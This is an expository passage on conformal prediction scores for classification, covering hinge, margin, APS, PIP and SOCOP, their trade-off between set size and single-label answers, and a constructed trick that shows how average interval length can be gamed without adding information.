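Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 so that hard inputs would get larger sets than easy ones. The u in the APS formula is a random number between 0 and 1. Boman points out that the coverage guarantee does not need this randomness, and got consistently smaller sets by replacing u with a small constant. RAPS, the regularised version, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking. The builder chooses the penalty's strength, λ, and the rank k after which it starts.

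Melki and colleagues designed the Penalized Inverse Probability (PIP) score for their weed sprayer. It adds to the hinge score the probabilities of the labels ranked above y, giving less weight to lower-ranked labels. The top label has none above it, so its PIP score equals its hinge score. The second label's PIP score is one plus its margin.

Here are the scores for the sharp and half-hidden photographs from the earlier example, with u = 1:

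| Photograph | Label | Probability | Hinge | Margin | APS | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| | dog | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.68 |
| | fox | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| | wolf | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| Half hidden | cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | dog | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| | fox | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 1.65 |
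| | wolf | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

"Wolf" has a hinge score of 0.97 for both photographs because the hinge score does not depend on the probabilities of the other labels. The margin score for "wolf" is 0.77 for the sharp photograph, where "cat" is by far the most probable label, and 0.47 for the half-hidden one. APS gives "dog" nearly the same score for both photographs, although "dog" is a serious alternative to "cat" only in the half-hidden one.

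The margin depends on the top label but not on the labels ranked between it and the label being scored. Melki and colleagues give three cases in which the top label has a probability of 0.3 and the label being scored has 0.1. The margin is 0.20 in all three, while PIP rises from 1.26 to 1.43 as the labels in between become more probable or more numerous.

Now suppose the thresholds are 0.89 for hinge, 0.50 for margin and 1.66 for PIP. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common and the probabilities are correct, all three methods have coverage close to 90%:

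| Score | Sharp | Half hidden | Average set size | Singleton rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | cat, dog | cat, dog | 2.0 | 0% | 91.5% |
| Margin | cat | cat, dog, fox, wolf | 2.5 | 50% | 90.0% |
| PIP | cat | cat, dog, fox | 2.0 | 50% | 88.5% |

This hinge threshold admits only labels with a probability of at least 0.11. That limits every set to at most nine labels, even if the classifier chooses among a thousand, and keeps the average set size down.

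The margin has no such limit. When one label leads all the others by more than the threshold, the set contains only that label. But when the top label's probability is no higher than the threshold, no label can trail it by more than the threshold, so every label stays in, even one with a probability of zero. Sets therefore tend to be either very small or complete, and complete sets greatly raise the average size when there are many labels. The signed predictability ranking behaves nearly the same way, since labels with tiny probabilities all have a margin close to p₁.

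The scores also differ in how they produce empty sets. The top label's margin is never above zero, and every other label's margin is never below zero. Ties aside, a threshold low enough to exclude any input's top label therefore excludes all lower-ranked labels for every input. The same reasoning applies to PIP, with 1 as the dividing line. Unlike margin and PIP, the hinge score can give one input an empty set while giving another two labels, and it did so at α = 0.2 for the blurred and half-hidden photographs. At high target error rates, such empty sets may account for part of hinge's lead on size.

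### From neural networks to other classifiers

Johansson, Linusson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-agnostic nonconformity functions for conformal classification*, were the first to report the pattern from a systematic comparison. They used 21 public data sets with more than two classes, and tested both single neural networks and ensembles in which each network was trained on a different resample of the data. Hinge gave a lower average set size, while margin gave a higher singleton rate, and both differences were statistically significant.

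It was still unclear whether this was a property of the scores or of neural networks. In *Impact of Model-Agnostic Nonconformity Functions on Efficiency of Conformal Classifiers*, Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021) tested eight types of classifier, including decision trees, support vector machines and nearest neighbours, on nine of the 21 data sets. They used five target error rates from 1% to 20%, giving 40 combinations of classifier and error rate per data set. They averaged each result over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, in which every tenth of the data serves once as the test set. They used four fifths of the remaining data for training and one fifth for calibration.

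In most of the combinations where the scores differed, margin gave more singletons and hinge gave smaller sets. The reverse never occurred on these nine data sets. In the remaining cases, one score did better on both measures, and it was usually margin. Hinge did better on both only twice, both times with AdaBoost at the same error rate.

Margin won on both measures with most classifiers on a data set named "balance". It also did so with nearest neighbours on every data set except the two where the choice of score made no difference. Aleksandrova and Chertov leave the reason open, but it may be that their nearest-neighbour classifier uses only five neighbours. Every probability is then a multiple of 0.2, and any label without a neighbour has a hinge score of 1. The margin score of such a label still varies: it is 1 when all five neighbours share another label, and 0.4 when the leading label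 has only two of the five. Hinge gives small sets only if the estimated probabilities are fine enough to rank the unlikely labels, and steps of 0.2 were too coarse for that.

The choice of score mattered most on data that were hard to classify. The singleton rate changed with the score by more than two percentage points in 5% of the combinations on the iris data, where no classifier had an error rate above 6%, and in 77.5% of those on the yeast data, where error rates ranged from 40% to 87%.

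A longer version of the study by Aleksandrova and Chertov shows the same trend under more controlled conditions. They generated four clusters of points on a plane and increased their overlap in five steps. The median error of the classifiers rose from 0.1% to 43%, and the share of combinations with a noticeable difference in singletons rose from zero to 92.5%.

The only reversal occurred on the easiest of these artificial data sets, where, with three classifiers at the 20% error rate, hinge gave more singletons and margin gave smaller sets. The classifiers were almost never wrong, so at this error rate the sets held one label or none. The average set size was therefore equal to the singleton rate, so the reversal means only that hinge returned slightly fewer empty sets.

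### Choosing between a margin set and a hinge set

Combining margin and hinge could be useful if margin finds more singletons and hinge gives smaller sets otherwise. Aleksandrova and Chertov calibrate hinge at the target error rate α and margin at α/2. For each input, they return the margin set if it is a singleton and the hinge set otherwise. In their experiments, the combination was never worse than hinge on either measure, and with some classifiers it beat both scores on both measures.

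The coverage guarantee applies to the hinge sets and to the margin sets separately, but it does not carry over to the combination, which chooses between them after seeing both. The combination can miss the true label only if at least one of the two sets misses it, which happens with probability at most α + α/2. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 1 − 1.5α, or 85% for a user who asked for 90%.

This worst case can occur. Suppose α is 0.1, the probabilities are correct and the calibration set is unlimited. Half the inputs are easy, with one label at probability 0.9 and another at 0.1. The other half are hard, with twenty labels at about 0.05 each. Hinge removes the least probable labels first, so all its errors fall on the hard inputs. Margin removes the runner-up on the easy inputs, because it trails the top label by 0.8, and keeps every label on the hard ones.

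| Method | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge at α = 0.1 | 2 labels, 100% coverage | 16 labels, 80% coverage | 90% |
| Margin at α = 0.05 | 1 label, 90% coverage | 20 labels, 100% coverage | 95% |
| Combination | 1 label, 90% coverage | 16 labels, 80% coverage | 85% |

Aleksandrova and Chertov acknowledge that they have no theorem for the combination and rely on measured error rates. They argue that margin, at half the target rate, will rarely produce enough wrong singletons to push the combination's error rate above the target. Averaged over their nine data sets, the combination made 10% errors at a target of 10% and 19% at a target of 20%. Hinge alone made only 9% errors at the 10% target, so the combination could add some errors without exceeding it. On the artificial data with the most overlap, the combination made 16% errors at a target of 15%.

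The excess is small, but some of the combination's advantage over hinge comes from making more errors. When the combination replaces a hinge set of several labels with a singleton, coverage can fall but cannot rise. A fair test would allow hinge the same number of errors. To restore the guarantee, a builder can choose two error rates that add up to α, such as α/2 for each score, but the hinge sets will be larger.

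### Six scores on plant images

PIP has the same aim but uses a single score and a single threshold, so the ordinary guarantee applies. Melki and colleagues tested it on WE3DS, a public collection of field photographs in which every pixel has a label. They cut the photographs into windows of 224 by 224 pixels and labelled each window by the class that filled most of it. Nearly all the windows showed soil, so they kept only 1,500 of the soil windows, chosen at random. They also dropped the five rarest plants, which left about 14,800 images in 13 classes.

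They trained one ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on 70% of the images. They split the remaining 4,400 or so into calibration and test parts 1,000 times, using the same splits for every score, and set the target coverage at 90%. They tested hinge, margin, APS, RAPS, PIP and RePIP, which is PIP with the RAPS penalty. For RAPS and RePIP, they started the penalty after the third-ranked class, since a useful set for the sprayer would hold at most a crop, a weed and soil. They tried several penalty strengths and chose 0.02, giving priority to singletons.

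All six scores reached 90% coverage on average. The other results were:

| Score | Average set size | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | smallest | well below margin and PIP |
| RePIP | second smallest | about 50% |
| APS and RAPS | slightly larger than hinge | well below margin and PIP |
| PIP | slightly larger again | about 50% |
| Margin | by far the largest, and unsteady from run to run | above 50% |

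The table has few numbers because Melki and colleagues published the results as violin plots, which show the spread of the 1,000 runs as a shape. Neither the paper nor its supplement tabulates means or variances. The order of the scores is clear, but it is unclear how many additional labels come with PIP's extra singletons.

Melki and colleagues attribute margin's unsteadiness to its strong dependence on the classifier's outputs, and the way margin builds its sets suggests a more specific cause. An image whose top probability is just below the threshold gets all 13 labels, while one just above it may get far fewer, so a small shift in the threshold between runs changes the size of many sets at once. PIP is less affected because its penalty grows with each place down the ranking, so some unlikely labels drop out even when no label is far ahead.

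RePIP had the best combination of results, with clearly smaller sets than PIP and no visible loss of singletons. The paper does not mention separate images for choosing the penalty, so RePIP and the other score with a penalty may have benefited slightly from tuning on the test images.

The 1,000 runs make the ranking reliable for this network and these images, but they all reuse the same trained network and pool of images, so they don't test what would happen with a retrained or different network. PIP and margin both produce singletons when the classifier is very confident in one label, and a network that is often confident and wrong would push the threshold up and lose many of those singletons. The number of classes also matters, since a margin set containing every label holds 13 labels here and would hold a thousand on ImageNet. One field photograph yields up to 35 windows, and a random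 division can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, which may make the network look more accurate than it would be in a new field.

*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (Melki, Bombrun and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group on the same task, includes hinge, margin, APS and PIP. It uses a larger network and a private collection of European crop and weed images. In two later comparisons, other researchers tested the older pattern on very different data, but neither comparison includes PIP.

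### Later tests on other data

In *Classification uncertainty for transient gravitational-wave noise artefacts with optimised conformal prediction*, Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2025) compared hinge with seven scores that have adjustable parameters, including a variant of margin. They used Gravity Spy, a network that sorts bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors into 22 classes. They tuned each score on half of the data, once for the smallest sets and once for the most singletons, and evaluated it on the other half. The target error rate was 10%, with a separate threshold for each class.

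Hinge gave sets of 4.26 labels on average, and none of the seven other scores gave smaller ones. Four of the seven gave their smallest sets at exactly the parameter values that turn them into the hinge score. Hinge also gave the fewest singletons, at 17.9%, while the others gave between 23.7% and 27.1% when tuned to produce singletons. One of the seven was the Brier score, which compares the whole list of probabilities with a perfect forecast for the candidate label. Malz and colleagues note that Johansson and colleagues had also found more singletons and larger sets with the Brier score than with hinge.

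This is good support for the pattern, from a different field and with a classifier that the researchers did not train. It does not show how much larger the sets must be to get the extra singletons, because each score uses different parameters for the singleton and size results. The labels are also imperfect because they combine volunteers' judgements with the network's own predictions.

Boman's results complicate the picture. Boman compared scores on three collections of photographs with four networks, and divided the data into calibration and test parts 100 times. The measure was the average set size over a range of target error rates, from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate. These are the medians for one of the networks, ResNet-50:

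| Score | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the label | 8.46 | 5.57 | 1.14 |
| Margin, on raw outputs | 8.12 | 5.35 | 1.11 |
| APS | 15.5 | 6.71 | 1.19 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| Distance to the class average | 8.53 | 2.78 | 1.08 |

The distance to the label is similar to hinge but also accounts for how evenly the probabilities are spread. Margin gives slightly smaller sets than this score in all three columns, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The difference arises because margin was computed here on raw outputs, called logits, which are the unbounded numbers a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. Boman found that margin did consistently badly on probabilities, as the earlier results suggest, but very well on logits.

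The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the top label has a probability of 0.5, labels at 0.01 and 0.00001 trail it by almost the same amount, 0.49 and 0.49999. But the top probability is 50 times the first and 50,000 times the second. Margin can therefore drop nearly impossible labels when it is computed on logits that it would have to keep when computed on probabilities. Boman's best results on logits mostly used the angle between lists of outputs instead of the simple difference, but the angle also avoids the probability scale. With two other networks on ImageNet, however, the distance to the label gave smaller sets than margin.

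Both scores did much worse on CIFAR-100 than the last one in the table, which compares the network's response to a new image with its average response to calibration images of the candidate class. This last score can use the network's internal features as well as its final probabilities, and it gave the smallest sets in ten of the twelve combinations of network and data. On CIFAR-100 it cut the average set size by about half, while the average sizes for margin and the distance to the label differed by only 0.22 labels. RAPS might have done better with tuning, since Boman used the same parameters everywhere.

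Boman measured only set size, so it remains unclear whether the margin score still gives more singletons when computed on logits. It may not, because its singletons and complete sets have the same cause when the score is computed on probabilities, and switching to logits removes many of the complete sets.

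## Experiments that exchange average set size for single-label answers

Each of the scores above strikes its own balance between small sets and singletons, and the user has to take that balance as it comes. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, made it adjustable. Their method, SOCOP, starts from an objective that combines both measures in one number:

share of sets with more than one label + λ × average set size.

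The user chooses a nonnegative λ, which is unrelated to the penalty in RAPS. The aim is to minimize the total while keeping coverage at or above 1 − α.

This objective can be used to compare the two methods on the ten inputs from the earlier example. Method A always returned two labels, so its total is 1 + 2.0λ. Method B returned 60% singletons and 2.2 labels on average, so its total is 0.4 + 2.2λ. Method B therefore has the lower, better total if λ is below 3, and Method A does if λ is above 3. Under this objective, one more singleton is worth 1/λ extra labels in total. Method B adds a third of a label for each singleton, so it is better when 1/λ is more than a third.

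### From the objective to a score

The objective rates a whole collection of sets, but conformal prediction needs a score for each label. To derive one, Wang and colleagues weigh coverage against set size. A set's value is η times the probability it covers, minus λ for each label and minus a further 1 if it has more than one label. The best set for an input is the one with the highest value, and finding it doesn't require looking at any other input.

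This best set always consists of the most probable labels, because swapping a less probable label for a more probable one makes the set more likely to contain the true label without changing its size. As the weight η rises, the set gains labels and never loses any. Each label therefore has a lowest η at which it enters the set, and SOCOP uses that value as the label's score.

Take an input whose four labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and let λ be 0.5:

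| Labels in the set | Probability covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 + 2.0 = 3.0 |

The first label adds 0.5 to the penalty and 0.5 to coverage, so it enters when the weight on coverage reaches 0.5/0.5 = 1. Adding only the second label would add another 1.5 to the penalty and 0.3 to coverage, which requires a weight of 5. Adding the second and third together adds 2.0 and 0.45, so both enter at a weight of 4.44. The fourth adds 0.5 and 0.05 and enters at 10. The set grows from one label to three without ever having two, because the fixed penalty applies only once and the third label adds just 0.5 to the total.

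The five rows are points on a graph with probability covered on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis. The lower convex hull of these points is the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath them. It touches the points for zero, one, three and four labels and passes below the point for two. Its corners give the possible set sizes, and the slopes of its segments, here 1, 4.44 and 10, are the scores. Once the labels are sorted by probability, a computer can find the hull in a single pass.

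The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. This input would get three labels with a threshold of 6 and one with a threshold of 4. The coverage guarantee holds for any λ fixed in advance, but how close the sets come to minimising the objective depends on the classifier's probabilities.

The possible sizes also depend on λ. For this input, a set of two labels is possible only when λ is above 1. When λ is below 1/7, the set jumps from one label to all four.

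Like margin and PIP, SOCOP takes the other labels' probabilities into account. With λ = 0.5, "dog" scores 11.8 for the sharp photograph of the cat and 3.7 for the half-hidden one, where "dog" is a serious alternative. A threshold of 9 gives "cat" for the first photograph and "cat, dog, fox" for the second, the same sets as PIP gave.

### Very large λ and λ = 0

When λ is very large, the fixed penalty has little effect, and the threshold at which a label enters the set is inversely proportional to its probability. This ranks labels exactly as the hinge score does, so SOCOP returns the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct.

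When λ is zero, every set with two or more labels receives the same fixed penalty, so such a set can include all the labels without increasing it. Wang and colleagues prove that the method then returns only the top label if its probability is high enough, and every label otherwise. Vovk and colleagues found the same pattern for signed predictability.

For the equally blurred wolves, foxes and dogs, signed predictability raised the share of single-label sets by 40 percentage points and the average set size by 0.2 labels, or half a label per additional singleton. SOCOP allows the set "fox, dog" only when λ is above 2, where a singleton is worth less than half a label.

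### The price of singletons in three tests

Wang and colleagues tested SOCOP at 95% target coverage on three datasets. These were ImageNet photographs, TissueMNIST microscope images of human kidney cells in eight classes, and MMLU exam questions with four options each. They divided the ImageNet photographs at random 100 times, each time using 10,000 to choose λ, 20,000 to calibrate and 20,000 to test. For MMLU, the classifier was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, and they used the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its answer.

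In the table, the smallest-set method is the hinge score and the pure singleton method is SOCOP with λ = 0. Empty sets were so rare that every non-singleton can be treated as a set with several labels. The last column gives the increase in average set size over the smallest-set method, divided by the percentage-point gain in singleton rate.

| Test | Method | Average set size | Non-singletons | Extra labels per point |
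|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152-v2 | Smallest-set | 2.27 | 46.6% | |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% | 0.021 |
| | Pure singleton | 249.5 | 24.9% | 11.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | Smallest-set | 1.29 | 22.4% | |
| | SOCOP | 1.36 | 17.5% | 0.013 |
| | Pure singleton | 136.2 | 13.5% | 15.2 |
| TissueMNIST | Smallest-set | 2.65 | 78.8% | |
| | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% | 0.013 |
| | Pure singleton | 4.93 | 56.2% | 0.10 |
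| MMLU | Smallest-set | 2.43 | 67.5% | |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% | 0.006 |
| | Pure singleton | 2.63 | 54.4% | 0.016 |

For ResNet152-v2, each percentage point gained in singleton rate adds 0.021 labels per input to the average set size. A point is one input in a hundred, so each additional singleton adds about 2.1 labels spread over the other sets, which seems a small increase. Going further, from SOCOP to the pure singleton method, adds about 20 labels per input for each point, or 2,000 labels for each additional singleton, because every photograph without a confident top label gets all 1,000 classes.

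Returning every option increases the average set size much less when there are only four, as on MMLU. There, the pure singleton method produces singletons 13 percentage points more often than the smallest-set method, with an average of only 0.2 more labels per question. A user who cares mostly about singletons might reasonably prefer it to SOCOP on this dataset.

SOCOP has less to gain when the classifier is more accurate. It raised the share of singletons by 9.6 percentage points with ResNet152-v2 but only 4.9 with the more accurate ViT-h-14. On ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder collection of photographs, SOCOP with ResNet152-v2 cut the share of non-singletons from 79.8% to 65.5%, a gain of 14.3 points. Average set size grew from 9.07 to 10.21 labels, and the increase per point gained rose to 0.08 labels.

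SOCOP also beat RAPS on both measures with all five networks on ImageNet. The researchers write that, to their knowledge, no earlier practical method aimed at the singleton objective. PIP's designers pursued much the same goal in 2024, though they did not derive the method from an explicit objective. The comparison includes neither PIP nor margin, so it's unclear whether SOCOP produces singletons with a smaller increase in average set size than they do.

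### Choosing λ

Wang and colleagues also ran ResNet152-v2 with many values of λ. Here are some of the results, with the price of each additional singleton compared with the row above:

| λ | Average set size | Non-singletons | Extra labels per additional singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (smallest-set) | 2.27 | 46.6% | |
| 1 | 2.35 | 41.9% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 39.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 36.0% | 3.4 |
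| 0.1 | 2.75 | 33.6% | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 3.11 | 31.5% | 17 |
| 0.01 | 5.08 | 27.9% | 55 |
| 0 (pure singleton) | 249.5 | 24.9% | about 8,100 |

With correct probabilities, the number of extra labels per additional singleton between two rows should lie between the rows' values of 1/λ. Between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it should be 5 to 10, and it was 9.3. The first two values are slightly above their ranges, probably because the network's probabilities are imperfect, but the others are within theirs. A user can therefore choose λ by deciding how many extra labels they would accept for one more singleton. A user who would accept ten can start with λ = 0.1.

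In the last two rows, raising λ, the weight on set size, from 0 to 0.01 lowers the share of single-label sets by only 3 percentage points but cuts the average set size from 249 labels to 5.

In the main experiments, the researchers used an algorithm called Kneedle to choose λ from 15 values between 0.05 and 1. Kneedle finds the "knee" of the curve, where further singletons start to require much larger increases in average set size. It rescales both axes to the range of the results, so the knee depends on which values of λ the researcher tries. Applied to the published averages, the rule gives λ = 0.2 if the values start at 0.05, but somewhere between 0.05 and 0.08 if they start at 0.01. The lower λ would give about three labels per set instead of two and a half. When Wang and colleagues chose λ to even out coverage between small and large sets, the same network averaged 3.37 labels per set,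 with 30.4% non-singletons.

The user should choose λ without using the calibration set, because otherwise the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, call the resulting drop in coverage "tuning bias". Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, avoid it by dividing the labelled data into three parts. They use the first to find a threshold for each candidate value of λ and the second to measure the loss for the resulting sets. They then recompute the threshold for the chosen value on the third part, which they did not use to choose it. This leaves fewer examples for calibration.

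Separate data protect the coverage but cannot determine how much a singleton is worth, which depends on how the sets are used. If a person has to review every set with more than one label, and five labels take about as long to review as two, a small λ makes sense. Set size matters more if the person has to run a laboratory test for every label.

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, make this judgement explicit, but their method has no coverage guarantee. The user specifies how useful a correct set of each size is, starting at 1 for a single label and decreasing for larger sets. A set that misses the true label scores 0. The method returns the set with the highest expected usefulness. In the simplest version, it returns either one label or all of them, and the user sets a penalty for returning all. With a penalty of 0.3,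 it returns a single label when that label's probability is above 0.7. SOCOP with λ = 0 has the same kind of cut-off, but the coverage target sets its value.

Mortier and colleagues also show that a reasonable-looking measure of usefulness can score a random guess as highly as a set that is certain to be correct. Suppose a set of s labels is worth 1/s if it contains the true label and nothing otherwise, and ten classes each have a probability of 0.1. Returning all ten is worth 0.1. Picking one at random is also worth 0.1 on average, although it is wrong nine times out of ten. Mortier and colleagues therefore require correct sets of more than one label to be worth more than 1/s.

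All these rules count labels as if they were interchangeable. A weed sprayer can act on a set with two kinds of weed as well as on a singleton, but SOCOP still gives that set the full penalty of 1 for having a second label. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead studies which sets give the best guarantee to a cautious user, who sees only the set and picks the action with the best worst case among its labels. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues let the user define the penalty for any set. In their dermatology example, a standard method returned nine diagnoses for a skin cancer, some benign and some malignant. With a penalty based on an expert classification of skin diseases, their method returned five, all malignant. Five related diagnoses may be more useful to a doctor than two that call for opposite treatments.

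### Tolerating two or three labels

Sometimes a set of two labels is nearly as good as a singleton, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a firm with two employees who can each check one label. SOCOP can handle such cases by applying the fixed penalty only to sets larger than a tolerated size.

With a tolerated size of two, the four labels in the earlier example have scores of 1, 1.67, 10 and 10. The set can now have two labels, but it jumps from two to four because the penalty applies to the third label and the fourth has the same score. With a tolerated size of three, the scores are 1, 1.67, 3.33 and 30, and the penalty applies only to the last label. If λ is zero, the method returns either the tolerated number of labels or all of them.

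A tolerated size of three might suit the weed sprayer. Wang and colleagues derive the extension but report no experiments with it.

### Larger sets for the hardest inputs

For ResNet152-v2 on ImageNet, average set size is only 0.2 labels higher with SOCOP than with the smallest-set method, but the average among sets with several labels rises from 3.7 to 5.0. Part of that larger increase arises because the easiest of these sets became singletons and dropped out of the average. But some sets must also have grown. The new singletons, 9.6% of the inputs, each lost at least one label, yet the overall average still rose, so the inputs that still have several labels must have gained at least about 0.8 labels each on average.

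These are the inputs on which the classifier is least sure and a person most needs help. On MMLU, SOCOP's sets with several labels average 3.5 of the four options, so they rule out only half an option on average. The smallest-set method's sets aren't much more helpful, averaging 3.1 options on such questions. On ImageNet, the difference between four candidates and five is probably tolerable, but with λ = 0.01 the sets with several labels average almost 16.

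### Dependence on estimated probabilities

SOCOP uses the sizes of the probabilities as well as their order, so an overconfident classifier can change which sets are possible. Suppose a classifier exaggerates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The order is the same, but with λ = 0.5 a set of two labels is now possible. Calibration still ensures coverage, but the exchange rate the user chose no longer applies exactly.

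Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It never changes the order of the labels for a single input, but it can change how labels from different inputs rank against each other. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which one input has three labels with probability 1/3 each and another has labels with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Strong scaling leaves the first input unchanged and moves the second to about 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the label that was at 1/4 now ranks above the first input's labels instead of below them. In the paper's experiments, scaling made the prediction sets smaller.

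Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found the opposite for adaptive methods such as APS, where scaling made coverage more even across classes but enlarged the sets. The two results are compatible because the earlier paper's method selects labels by their individual probabilities, while APS adds probabilities up. SOCOP's scores depend on single labels in some places and on sums over several labels in others. Wang and colleagues did not test how temperature scaling affects SOCOP, so anyone who recalibrates a classifier should choose λ again afterwards.

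## A constructed method that shrinks sets without making them more useful

When two methods have equal coverage, researchers usually prefer the one with the smaller average set size. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a method called the Prejudicial Trick that exploits this preference. It takes an existing method and replaces the prediction set with a useless one for a random share of inputs. Coverage stays the same, but the average set can still become smaller. They present the trick as a warning rather than a method to use.

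### Two doctors and a coin

Their example has two doctors, Alice and Bob, who estimate how long patients will take to recover. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years".

Bob's intervals contain the true recovery time for 0.75 × 80% = 60% of patients, the same share as Alice's. Their average length is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 years, compared with 4 years for Alice's. But Bob has no information that Alice lacks. He tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover immediately, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

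The general version works on top of any conformal method:

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1.
2. For each new input, toss a weighted coin. With probability 1 − p, return an empty set in classification, or the model's single predicted value in regression.
3. Otherwise, run the original method at the stricter target error rate α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p.

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, one input in twenty gets the useless answer, and these answers account for half of the permitted errors. The other inputs get sets with a target coverage of 0.9/0.95 ≈ 94.7%, so overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7% ≈ 90%.

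The regression version seems more dangerous because a zero-length interval looks like an extremely confident forecast, while an empty set is obviously not an answer.

### When the average gets shorter

Let L(c) be the average length of the original method's intervals at coverage c, and let c = 1 − α be the target. The trick returns intervals with coverage c/p a share p of the time and intervals of zero length otherwise, so its average length is p × L(c/p). This is less than L(c) when

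L(c/p) / (c/p) < L(c) / c.

The method therefore shortens the average only if the length per unit of coverage is lower at the stricter level. For the doctors, 5/0.8 = 6.25 is lower than 4/0.6 ≈ 6.67. If it took 6 years for 80% of patients to recover, the first ratio would be 7.5, and Bob's average would be 4.5 years, longer than Alice's.

For intervals that extend equally far on both sides of a forecast, the condition depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Widening the interval slightly always costs the same length, but it gains more coverage where errors are common. The trick shortens the average if errors just beyond the edge of the interval are more common than errors of a typical size inside it. Here is the formula applied to four patterns of error, with α = 0.1 and p = 0.95:

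| Sizes of the errors | Length at 90% coverage | Length at 94.7% coverage | Average with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered around 10, above and below the forecast | 22.56 | 23.24 | 22.08 |
| Between 0 and 1, large errors more common | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| Between 0 and 1, all sizes equally common | 1.80 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| Bell curve centred on the forecast | 3.29 | 3.88 | 3.68 |

In the first row, the interval covers almost nothing until it reaches the clusters, and then a little more length covers nearly everything. Min and colleagues simulated data with two such clusters. At a target coverage of 80% and p = 0.96, the trick reduced the average length from 21.89 to 21.26. They also solve the case in the second row exactly. If the share of errors up to size r is r², the trick multiplies the average length by √p.

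The last row is the Gaussian case, in which small errors are the most common and the trick makes the average 12% longer. Errors at the edge of the interval are then always rarer than those inside, so the trick fails for every α and every p. (The published proof of this result has a sign error near the end, but the result is correct.)

In classification, the trick also fails to reduce the average set size when the original method ranks labels by their true conditional probabilities, because that average is already the smallest possible. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred photographs, the smallest sets at 90% coverage averaged 1.6 labels, and the trick with p = 0.95 would raise the average to about 1.75.

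### Coverage for each input

Checking coverage separately for different kinds of input would not catch the trick, because the coin ignores the input. If the original method reaches whatever coverage the user requests at every input, the trick does too, since p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α for each of them. Min and colleagues note that Barber and colleagues had already used similar randomness to study the limits of coverage at each input.

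The trick can make a method look fairer when the original version covers some groups badly. Min and colleagues divided five data sets into groups in 15 ways and recorded the coverage of the worst-covered group each time. The trick raised this coverage in 12 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. The largest rise, on a survey of medical spending, was from 75.5% to 81.8%. With p = 0.95, the wider intervals must have covered about 86% of the worst group to produce that result, so the widening added more coverage for that group than the coin removed.

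### Ten data sets with an added bias

Min and colleagues then tested the trick on ten public regression data sets, using a small neural network and the distance between forecast and true value as the score. They set α = 0.1 and p = 0.95 and averaged over five runs. Coverage stayed close to 90%, and the average length fell on nine of the ten data sets. Five of them are shown here:

| Data set | Added bias | Original length | Length with the trick |
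|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (BIKE) | 10 | 20.46 | 19.59 |
| Concrete strength | 5 | 10.32 | 9.87 |
| Medical spending (MEPS-19) | 20 | 42.34 | 41.92 |
| Facebook comments, first set | 10 | 20.81 | 20.80 |
| Facebook comments, second set | 10 | 20.97 | 21.01 |

The bias is a constant the researchers added to imitate a model that fits the data badly. They added it to the labels according to the main text, but to the network's output according to the appendix. Either way, it shifts every error by the same amount.

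This bias accounts for nearly all of the length. If every forecast is off by 10 in the same direction, the interval has to extend 10 units to reach the true values, and it extends just as far the other way unnecessarily. On BIKE, these two extensions make up 20 of the 20.46 units. When the researchers raised the bias to 40, the length became 80.46. Moving from 90% to 94.7% coverage lengthens the BIKE intervals by less than 1%, to about 20.62, while replacing one interval in twenty with a point cuts the average length by 5%. Anyone who noticed the constant error could shorten the intervals far more by subtracting it from the forecasts.

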